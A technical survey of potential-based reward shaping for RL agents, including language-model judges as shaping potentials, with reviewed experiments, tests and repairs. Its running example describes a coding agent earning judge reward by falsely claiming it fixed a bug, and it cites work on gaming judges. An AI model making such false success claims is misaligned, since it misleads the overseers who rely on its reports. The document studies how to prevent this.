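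Averaged over ten training runs, the shaped agents reached a good strategy sooner than the unshaped ones, and both groups ended with the optimal strategy. Lidayan and colleagues also tried giving the count itself as a bonus on each pull. Those agents stayed with the first arm that gave a reward, even when later pulls suggested it was the bad one. If an agent picks its first arm at random and gets a reward, that arm is the bad one a tenth of the time, so the bonus caused an avoidable loss that training never removed.

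Another of their experiments is close to the case of the state-keyed learner above. It has a single state and 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried since training began. The learner is DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and it has no access to this number. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.9 more shaping reward for trying a new lever than for repeating an old one.

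The shaped learner tried more levers on average and still settled on the one that gives reward. Unlike the claim judge's score, this potential can't rise and reset in every episode. It stops changing when the agent stops finding new levers, and from then on shaping deducts the same amount for every pull. By contrast, a bonus for varied behaviour over the last ten pulls made the agent keep switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

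### A car in a valley

Lidayan and colleagues also compared a potential that depends on the state with one that depends on the history, in a standard task called Mountain Car. The car starts in a valley and is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first gain speed by going up the opposite slope. The task gives a reward of −1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained PPO ten times with each reward.

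| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, paid at every step | the car moved further from the bottom early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| the same distance as a potential | no harm to the final policy, but no faster learning |
| the largest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, as a potential | the car reached the goal sooner and kept the right objective |

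Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the state potential failed because it penalises the car for rolling back, which the car must do to build up speed. The largest distance so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. The value network's only inputs are position and velocity, so its estimates can't account for that distance, but the distance changes little late in training.

A second difference between the two potentials may explain part of the result. The state potential drops to zero at the end of each episode, but the record carries over to the next episode, so its final value stays in the return. A rise of 0.1 in the record, which the trainer multiplies by 10, adds 1 to the return at the end of a 200-step episode, or 0.13 after discounting to the start. Among early episodes that fail, those that set a new record therefore get a higher return. By Theorem 4.3, this advantage shrinks as the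 record approaches its limit, but it does change the objective early in training.

So the experiment doesn't show that a potential has to depend on history to be useful. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the car's speed as the potential in the same task. Speed depends only on the present state, and it also falls whenever the car turns around. Over ten runs, DQN solved the task reliably with this potential but not without shaping. The two experiments used different learners, but speed is also a better hint than distance, because the car can't reach the goal without it.

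Another experiment by Lidayan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built a row of eight states with a reward at the far end and a television near the start that switches at random between two of the states. A reward for surprising observations made a Q-learning agent watch the television and collect almost no reward from the task. They then tried two potentials in its place, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy so far of a model that predicts what happens next. Each potential sped up learning on its own, although the first depends on the state and the second on the history of training.

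### Scores that reward only the next step

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests a history potential in a task where the best action can be calculated exactly. The agent has to identify one of four hidden targets, and it can call six tools. Each tool costs 1 or 2 and returns one of three results with known probabilities. The reward for a correct answer is δ to the power of the total cost, with δ between 0.96 and 0.995, and the reward for a wrong answer is zero.

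Some tools are useful mainly because of what they make possible next. One such tool shows which pair contains the target, and others distinguish the two members of a particular pair. The best plan accounts for later calls, whereas a short-sighted rule is based only on how much a call would improve an answer given right after it.

Wu and colleagues trained small transformers with three kinds of reward:

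- The outcome reward depends only on the final answer.
- The one-step reward measures how much a call raises a confidence score based on all the evidence so far, after allowing for its cost. Training credits each call only with its own reward and ignores what follows.
- The third reward adds a history potential to the outcome reward. The potential is the probability of the likeliest target given the evidence, multiplied by δ to the power of the cost so far, plus a deliberate distortion of at most 0.05. The final potential is zero.

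The state doesn't determine the potential, because transcripts with the same hidden target and remaining budget can contain different evidence. Wu and colleagues then looked at 1,024 situations where the best plan and the short-sighted rule lead to different actions. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training reward | Followed the best plan | Followed the short-sighted rule | Neither |
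|---|---|---|---|
| outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| one-step | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| outcome plus history potential | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

The 0.8-point difference between the first and last rows is smaller than the variation between training runs, about 2 points. We would expect this from the baseline argument, because Wu and colleagues used PPO with γ and λ both equal to 1. They didn't compare how quickly the agents learned, so the experiment shows that the potential was harmless but not that it helped.

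The agent with the one-step reward tracked the same evidence as the outcome-trained agent but chose differently. Wu and colleagues could read the probabilities of the four targets from the one-step agent's internal activations almost as accurately as from the outcome-trained agent's.

They then kept a version of the one-step reward fixed and varied only the discount, which sets how much credit each call receives for later rewards. This credit ranges from none at a discount of 0 to full credit at a discount of 1.

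| Discount on later rewards | Situations where the reward fails to put the best plan's action first, out of 1,024 | Agent followed the best plan | Average task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 6.9% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 836 | 21.0% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 482 | 49.0% | 0.737 |
| 0.90 | 58 | 84.3% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 87.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0 | 87.9% | 0.750 |

With full credit, the rewards add up to the confidence in the final answer, adjusted for cost, minus the confidence at the start. The confidence here is the exact probability of being right, so its average equals the average task return. The same step rewards lead to the short-sighted rule or the best plan, depending only on how the learner adds them up. If a language-model judge were overconfident about some answers, its average confidence would not match the average task return, and this matters because the confidence in the final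 answer replaces the task reward.

The discount of 0.95 was enough only for these 1,024 situations, which exclude close decisions. In a broader set of 4,096 situations, the reward failed to favour a best action in 24 cases with a discount of 0.95 and in none with a discount of 0.99.

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1.5B language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English. Again, the outcome reward led to behaviour closer to the best plan, and the one-step reward to behaviour closer to the short-sighted rule. They didn't test the history potential in this version.

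### How accurate the judge has to be

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a small vision-language model as the judge. The judge compares two pictures of a robot arm and picks the one closer to the goal. A network is trained on these choices to score each picture, and the score becomes the potential. Like the Q-learner above, the robot's learner reuses old data and updates its estimates using its own earlier estimates. It avoids the Q-learner's problem because each picture shows only the current scene, not the path that led to it. The trainer also recomputes the shaping rewards in the stored data when the network changes.

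The study compares this potential with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the score itself as a reward. In this study, the trainer adds that reward to the task reward. Always choosing the first picture would give 49.5% accuracy.

| Task | Judge's accuracy | Score as a potential | Score as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| open a microwave | 75.3% | faster than no shaping | similar gain |
| turn on a burner | 70.2% | faster | interfered with learning |
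| use a light switch | 60.4% | faster | interfered with learning |
| press a button | 59.4% | faster, even than with a hand-made reward | interfered with learning |
| open a window | 54.7% | faster | similar gain |
| open a door | 48.5% | slightly faster | fell below no shaping |
| open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly faster | fell below no shaping |

The judge's accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in learning speed. Learning was quick and reliable on the button task. It was slower on the microwave task, even though the judge was more accurate there, because the kitchen robot has more joints to control and more objects around it. Each method had only five runs per task, and many unshaped runs never reached the goal, so small gains could be due to chance.

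A controlled test on the door task gives a clearer answer. The researchers replaced the model with a program that knew the correct choice and reversed it in a fixed share of cases. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster when the program was more accurate, and clear gains began at 60%. Below 50%, the potential tends to reward moving away from the goal. Agents learned the task even when all of the program's choices were wrong, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether these agents ever did worse than agents trained without shaping.

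Using the judge's scores as a potential therefore worked despite errors that would have damaged a reward. A mediocre judge still saved time, though a bad one mostly did not. This tolerance for error depends on the learner exploring enough to reach the goal without the judge's help, which was possible in the door task.

### Scale and starting estimates

A judge can rank every state correctly and still give unhelpful rewards, because the size of the scores matters too. Müller and Kudenko work this out for the first updates of Q-learning. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises after its first use only if

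r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) > (1 − γ)Q₀,

where r is the task's own reward. With an estimate above the others, the learner will repeat the action. With an estimate below them, it will try something else.

Suppose γ is 0.9, r is 0 and the estimates start at zero. A step that raises the judge's score from 0.60 to 0.65 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.60 = −0.015, so the learner at first avoids it. From 0.60, the score has to rise by more than about 0.067 for the reward to be positive. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.006.

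The final reward in an episode limits how large the scores can be. If the coding agent submits a correct fix when its score is 0.9, it receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the estimate for submitting rises. If the trainer doubles all the scores, the same success gives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The objective is unchanged, but the first successful submission now lowers the estimate for submitting. To avoid this, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps its potentials below 0.9 in tasks where the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

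Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to every potential except the final zero. Adding b/(γ − 1) raises each reward before the last by b, which they set to (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. If the estimates Q₀ start at 1, r is 0 and γ is 0.9, then b is 0.1 and the trainer subtracts 1 from each score. The constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it adds the same amount to every total.

They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95, where the potential measured how close the agent was to the goal. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They started the estimates at −1, 0 or 1 and ran five trials with each combination of starting value and constant. Only the agents with the matching constant found the best route within 250,000 steps, although the others had the same objective and an equally accurate potential.

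The formula worked less well when the task reward was changed to −1 per step. The required constant lowers the potentials by about 20, so ending an episode in any way, even by running out of time, earns a shaping reward of about 20. Some agents found the best route quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. Over a whole episode, the large final reward only replaces the extra 1 per step that the agent would have received by continuing, but an agent with few records has not yet learned this.

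Müller and Kudenko also tried different constants with DQN. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, values of b at or below zero sped up learning, while positive values left the agent close to the minimum score. In Mountain Car, where each step costs 1, b = 1 worked best, as the formula suggests. A trainer can't always apply the formula this directly, because a neural network's estimates for unvisited states change during training.

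No constant added to the scores removes every misleading reward. In the coding example, subtracting 1 from the scores gives the rise from 0.60 to 0.65 a reward of 0.085, but staying at 0.60 now earns 0.04. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially with the score. If the constant matches the starting estimates and the task's own reward, the smallest rise that earns a positive reward is then the same at every score. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, that rise is about 0.015.

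## How can a judge's scores be tested and repaired?

A trainer can check the conditions without knowing how the judge works, by logging its scores, editing its inputs and restoring saved copies of the environment.

| Test | What it needs | What counts as failure | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| add up the logged rewards | the rewards that reached the learner, the first score and γ | a discounted sum other than −Φ₀ | objective: the scores cancel and the final potential is zero |
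| score one transcript repeatedly | many readings with each prompt in use | different averages for "before" and "after" readings | objective: both uses of a score agree |
| edit later turns | two finished transcripts with the same opening | different scores for the shared opening, beyond noise | objective: each score is fixed before the next action |
| restore one state under different transcripts | a saved environment and several transcripts that lead to it | different average scores | only whether the score is state-determined |
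| do and undo an action | a reversible action | a nonzero undiscounted sum of score changes | objective if the judge rates each step's progress, otherwise only whether the score is state-determined |
| change the hidden state | a change that the transcript doesn't reveal | no pass or fail | how much of the state the score can reflect |

### Adding up the rewards

The easiest test uses only the training logs. For each episode, the trainer multiplies the shaping reward at each step t by γᵗ, adds the results and compares the sum with −Φ₀. The rewards must be the ones the learner used, after any clipping or rescaling. If the scheme is correct, the two numbers agree in every episode apart from rounding, so one clear mismatch reveals a fault.

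The size of the gap helps identify the cause. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the coding agent makes a repair, claims success and submits. The scores before these three actions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, so the sum should be −0.30.

| Fault | Logged rewards | Discounted sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.03, 0.51, −0.90 | −0.30 | 0 |
| the trainer keeps the last score | −0.03, 0.51, −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| the changes leave out γ | 0, 0.60, −0.90 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
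| the trainer limits rewards to ±0.3 | −0.03, 0.30, −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| the trainer subtracts an average of −0.14 per turn | 0.11, 0.65, −0.76 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Comparing several episodes helps distinguish these causes. If the trainer keeps the last score, the gap is γⁿΦₙ and varies with that score. If it subtracts a fixed average from every turn, the gap depends only on the episode's length. Clipping produces a gap only where the score jumps. If the learner reuses old episodes, the log should also record which version of the judge gave each score.

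This test can't detect hindsight scoring, because the rewards still add up to −Φ₀.

### Reading the same text again

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested its judge by having it mark 10 fixed solutions 10 times each against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Repeated verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time, and the judge's attributions to particular steps agreed 99.7% of the time. This judge was far more consistent than the judges that rate whole responses on a scale. The yes-or-no questions may be the reason, but the tasks differ too much to tell.

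Random disagreement between scores is not a failure if the trainer stores each score, but a systematic difference between a "before" prompt and an "after" prompt is. Detecting that difference takes many readings. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then 100 readings with each prompt leave a standard error of 0.014 in the difference. This is too large to establish a bias of 0.02, which can add almost 1 to the return of a 50-turn episode. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 800 readings per prompt, which can be spread over many transcripts. The trainer can also avoid the problem by having the judge read each transcript only once.

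### Editing later turns

For the third test, the trainer takes a finished episode, keeps everything before action t and replaces the rest, for example by turning a success into a failure, then runs the complete scoring software on both versions. All scores up to and including Φₜ should match, apart from noise. The edit must change action t itself, because Φₜ must not depend on that action, and a judge might read the proposed action before scoring the current point.

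A judge automatically passes the test if the trainer calls it during the episode and gives it only the text so far. The test mainly checks the software around the judge, which could, for instance, let the judge open the repository after the episode has ended and see the final files while scoring an early turn.

A similar check covers the first score, Φ₀. The trainer gives the same requests to a weak and a strong version of the agent and compares their average Φ₀. A difference means the judge has information about the policy.

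### Restoring one state under different transcripts

To find out whether a score is state-determined, the trainer saves the environment at some point and collects several transcripts that can lead to exactly that state. Rewriting only the agent's comments, as in *Gaming the Judge*, is the easiest way to produce them. After repeating this for several states, the trainer splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

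total variance = variance of the state averages + average variance within a state.

A score that depends only on the state has no variance within a state. The next table compares the judge that rewards claims with a judge that relies mostly on hidden tests but adds 0.1 for a claim.

| True state | Transcript | Claim judge | Mostly hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| bug present | nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.2 |
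| bug present | claim | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| bug fixed | repair | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| bug fixed | repair, claim | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | *variance between states* | 0 | 0.0625 |
| | *variance within states* | 0.09 | 0.0025 |

All of the first judge's variance lies within states, compared with 4% of the second's. Neither score is state-determined, but the second is close.

Noise in a judge's scores also adds to the measured variance within a state. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each transcript is scored four times, the averages have a noise variance of 0.0025, as large as the second judge's real effect. The trainer can estimate this variance from the repeated scores and subtract it. If the task has a step limit, the transcripts must also have the same number of steps left, because that number is then part of the state.

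If two transcripts that reach the same state reproducibly get different scores, the score depends on more than the state. Finding no such differences in a set of transcripts is much weaker evidence that the score depends only on the state, because the next transcript might contain a phrase that changes it.

Some judges fail this test by design. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) scores unfinished attempts at software tasks to decide which ones to continue. Its score combines a language model's verdict with a rule that penalises repeated commands, failed commands and edits made without first searching, reading or testing. Two agents with identical repositories can therefore get different scores. This is reasonable for choosing branches. Using the score as a potential wouldn't change the objective either, provided the three conditions held.

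### Going around a loop

In the loop test, the agent takes an action and reverses it, for example by renaming a function and changing the name back. The trainer adds up the changes in score without discounting. If the score is a potential on the true state, the sum is zero because the agent is back where it started.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop can have a nonzero sum even when the potential is correct. If the potential at the start is 0.7 and γ is 0.9, a two-step loop earns 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.7 ≈ −0.13. Individual steps in the loop can still earn positive rewards, but, as Bahrpeyma stresses, the theorem rules out an agent raising its total return by looping.

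The meaning of a failed test depends on how the trainer uses the judge. Suppose the judge scores whole transcripts, and its score falls from 0.7 to 0.6 because the agent wasted two steps and ended up back in the same state. The score depends on more than the state, but it can still be a safe potential on transcripts. If the judge instead rates the progress of each step and the trainer uses those ratings directly as rewards, the agent can gain reward by repeating any loop whose ratings have a positive sum.

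The theory behind this test treats shaping as a gradient. On a hilly landscape, the gradient gives the slope at each point, and a walker's net change in height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues carry this over to a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are possible moves. The potential is the height of each point, and the gradient assigns to each arrow the number

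(grad Φ)(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is the shaping reward. The discounted return along a path takes the place of the integral of the slope.

In calculus, the curl shows whether a vector field could be the gradient of some function. Jenner and colleagues define curl for rewards on "diamonds", which are pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. The curl is the discounted reward along one path minus the discounted reward along the other. The paths must be equally long because the final potential would otherwise be discounted by different amounts.

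If a reward is the change in some potential, its curl is zero on every diamond. The converse holds for a bounded reward, and gives a bounded potential, if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that meet again in one state. Few real tasks meet this condition everywhere, since some actions can't be undone or reordered, so zero curl on a sample of diamonds is evidence, but not proof, that the reward comes from a potential.

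Suppose an agent has to fix a function and update its documentation, in either order, and γ is 1. The judge rates the fix at 0.5 and the documentation at 0.3 when the fix comes first. In the other order, it rates the documentation at 0.2 and the fix at 0.4. The totals are 0.8 and 0.6, so the curl is 0.2. No potential that depends only on the state of the repository can produce these ratings.

Jenner and colleagues also prove that any reward on a finite graph splits uniquely into a gradient and a remainder that contains no gradient part. When all moves have equal weight, the gradient comes from the potential whose changes best fit the ratings by least squares. In the example, the fitted potentials are 0 at the start, 0.45 after the fix alone, 0.25 after the documentation alone and 0.70 at the end. Each rating differs from the fitted change by 0.05. The size of the remainder measures the judge's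 inconsistency, and a trainer can repair the scores by replacing the ratings with the fitted potential, set to zero at the end of the episode. This repair discards the judge's preference for one order over the other, which may have been useful.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of judges for robot tasks, links the same kind of consistency to the existence of a single potential defined on all task states. Judges that compare two moments directly generally lack this consistency, because their rating from A to C need not equal the rating from A to B plus the rating from B to C. Their totals then change with the number of moments they compare. This suggests adapting the test to tasks without reversible actions by scoring an episode turn by turn, scoring it again using every second turn, and comparing the totals.

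Any such test has to match environment states rather than transcripts. Two different transcripts never merge, so a graph of transcripts has no paths that split and rejoin, and every reward passes the test.

### Changing what the transcript doesn't show

The last test changes something the transcript doesn't reveal, such as the contents of an unopened file, while keeping the transcript the same. If the judge reads only the transcript, its score will change only by noise. A larger change means the judge has another source of information, and the trainer should then make sure the agent can't read the shaping rewards during the episode.

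This test also shows how little a state-determined score can express if the judge sees only the transcript. The transcript "repair" can occur whether the bug is fixed or still present, and the judge has to give it a single score. A state-determined score would therefore be the same in both states, and since the coding example has no other states, it would be constant until the episode ends.

A constant score passes every test above and gives no guidance. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about judges whose scores form part of the reward. If the judge gives every attempt at a problem the same score, the attempts rank as they would by their chance of success alone. A trainer should also check that the scores separate good work from bad. The rubric in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* did this, with correct solutions meeting 74.2% of its suggested criteria and incorrect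 ones meeting 24.7%.

### Storing scores and setting the last one to zero

Small code changes can fix many failures of the first test. The trainer calls the judge once at each point, stores the score for both shaping rewards that use it, and replaces the last score with zero. It must also either remove clipping and per-turn averages or make up the difference they cause at the end.

Storing the scores loses no learning signal and requires fewer calls to the judge. The judge's random errors still make the shaping rewards noisier, but the trainer can average repeated scores before storing the result.

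Setting the final potential to zero removes some signal. When all attempts at a task fail, their totals are equal again, and the trainer loses the partial credit that Hu and colleagues deliberately kept in *Tev*. The deduction also falls on the last step, so a learner may at first avoid submitting.

### Subtracting a bonus later

Sometimes the judge gives a bonus for each step and no potential is at hand. Forbes and colleagues developed two repairs for this case, originally for bonuses that encourage exploration, which the field calls intrinsic motivation. The first is potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM. It pays every bonus Fₜ as usual until the last step and then subtracts them all. For an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the new rewards are

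F′ₜ = Fₜ for every step before the last,

F′ₙ₋₁ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ) for the last step, with n = N.

Dividing by powers of γ makes up for the discounting between the payment and the deduction. The last step's own bonus is never paid.

The second repair, Generalized Reward Matching or GRM, lets the trainer choose when to subtract each bonus. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of step i's bonus that the trainer subtracts at step t:

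F′ₜ = Fₜ − [m(t, 0)F₀/γᵗ + m(t, 1)F₁/γᵗ⁻¹ + … + m(t, t)Fₜ].

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the trainer can't subtract a bonus before adding it. A simple schedule subtracts every bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

Suppose a trainer pays the coding agent 0.5 for each claim, γ is 0.9, and the agent takes four steps.

| Step | Action | Original bonus | PBIM | GRM, D = 1 | GRM, D = 2 |
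|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | claim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | repair | 0 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 2 | claim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 3 | submit | 0 | −1.24 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| | *discounted sum* | 0.905 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a delay of D = 1, the trainer gives a bonus and takes it back on the next step, which is the same as look-back advice. With a delay as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can express every potential-based reward that meets their condition, so a schedule is a way to build a safe reward from bonuses but adds no new safe rewards.

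Both methods require that a bonus not depend on later actions, so the trainer should run the editing test first. A learner that uses only each attempt's total reward gets no signal from the bonuses, because they always add up to zero. For other learners, a short delay leaves little of the original hint, while a long delay lets a bad hint mislead the agent for longer.

### DoorKey and the cliff

Forbes and colleagues tested these repairs in MiniGrid DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent sees only part of the grid and must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They added an exploration bonus of α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current position in this episode, whether or not the agent had the key. An agent can collect more of this bonus by taking longer to reach the goal.

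The agents trained with PPO for 10 million steps. The table shows two settings with γ = 0.995. An agent counts as converged if it reached the goal in every episode near the end of training.

| Added reward | Steps to converge, α = 0.02 | Final episode length | Steps to converge, α = 0.025 | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | 634.8 | never | 634.8 |
| original bonus | 2.88 million | 60.5 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
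| PBIM | never | 635.9 | never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, average removed | 1.67 million | 51.8 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | never | 634.5 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, average removed | 2.62 million | 36.3 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.17 million | 37.6 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, average removed | 1.50 million | 37.1 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

The original bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent still took about 60 steps instead of 37. With GRM and a delay of 10 steps, the agent found the goal sooner and kept its routes short. Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the game, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

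PBIM has the same objective as GRM but did much worse. It gives positive bonuses until the last step, then makes one large deduction, so the agent first learns that the end of an episode is bad. Over a full 640-step episode with γ = 0.995, the deduction for the first bonus is about 25 times the bonus. Subtracting the average from each reward reduces this problem.

A one-step delay has a different weakness. Neighbouring positions often have similar bonuses, so the repaired reward is close to F − F/γ, which is slightly negative, and most negative where the bonus is highest. This discourages the agent from staying in the places the bonus was meant to favour. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, both versions with a one-step delay converged more slowly than an agent with no bonus. GRM with a delay of 10 and no average removed took 1.01 million steps there, compared with 1.46 million for the original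 bonus and 2.95 million for no bonus.

Cliff Walking tests whether a repair can neutralise a bonus that the agent doesn't need. The agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and gains 100 at the goal. The best route takes 13 steps and earns 88 points. Forbes and colleagues trained Q-learning agents ten times with each reward, using a strong bonus for unfamiliar positions.

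The agents found the best route in about 500 episodes without the bonus, but needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards with the original bonus. Agents trained with the repaired bonuses that had the average removed learned about as fast as those without a bonus. In the final tests, only the agents without a bonus and those with a one-step delay took the best route in every run. In a longer grid, 50 squares wide, the final routes of all methods differed by only about one step on average, so that experiment provides little evidence about which repair is best.

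### Information that outlasts the episode

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling all bonuses at the end of an episode when the potential measures what the agent has learned. An agent that learns how an unfamiliar tool works still knows this in the next episode, but PBIM cancels the whole reward for learning it. They therefore prefer a potential that carries over between episodes.

Their objection is strong for learners judged on the whole of training. It is weaker against a fixed judge that scores progress on one task, because a half-finished repair has no value once the trainer restores the repository. A trainer who carries the potential over keeps the signal about lasting information but must accept the temporary change in the objective.

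### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues call their method of fading out advice policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. They train the usual action values Q on the task reward alone and a second set, Φ, on the negative of the advice. When the agent wants the best action, it picks the one that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent follows only the task values.

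C determines how much signal the agent gets and how long bad advice can do harm. In the two-by-two grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 50 for good advice and C = 5 for bad advice. They chose these values for giving the best results, but a trainer with an untested judge doesn't know whether the judge's advice is good or bad.

Fading out the shaping reward also fails if the agent still needs it when it disappears. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* adapted PIES to Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely earn points without an exploration bonus. The bonus faded gradually and reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as that point approached and never recovered.

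### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

The method that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proposes, ADOPS, works from its value estimates for the task, V_E and Q_E, and for the bonuses, V_I. For each action, it computes

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(next) − F,

which is how much the bonus F could rise before the action looked as good as the agent's current policy. ADOPS then adds a correction to F:

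- If the action is worse than the policy's average for the task, the correction is the smaller of 0 and Ω − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- Otherwise, the correction is the larger of 0 and Ω.

Suppose the coding agent chooses equally often between a repair worth 0.8 and a claim worth 0.6, so V_E is 0.7. The judge gives −0.3 for the repair and 0.5 for the claim, so the claim has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.5. After correction, the expected future bonuses are close to zero, so V_I can be ignored. For the claim, Ω is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.4, and ADOPS cuts its bonus to just under 0.1. For the repair, Ω is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.2, and its penalty shrinks to −0.1. The repair's total is now 0.7 and the claim's is slightly less. A claim bonus of 0.05 would have needed no correction, because the claim's total would have been 0.65, already below 0.7.

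The bonuses no longer have to cancel, and they may depend on later actions. This keeps more of the signal than PBIM or GRM and avoids PBIM's growing deduction. With γ = 0.99, PBIM's deduction for a bonus on the first step is about 7 times the bonus after 200 steps and 23,000 times after 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long, the PBIM agents never scored a point. The deduction doesn't grow if γ is 1, as it often is for language-model agents.

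In the same game, GRM also scored significantly below the original bonus. The best version of ADOPS left the bonus uncorrected at first and phased in the correction during training. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the original bonus (p = 0.038).

ADOPS needs value estimates for both the task and the bonuses, which GRPO doesn't produce. Before the agent's first success, the task estimates may be zero for every action. No action then looks worse than average, so ADOPS doesn't reduce any bonuses. An agent that has never fixed a bug can still learn to claim that it has, which can delay its first real fix.
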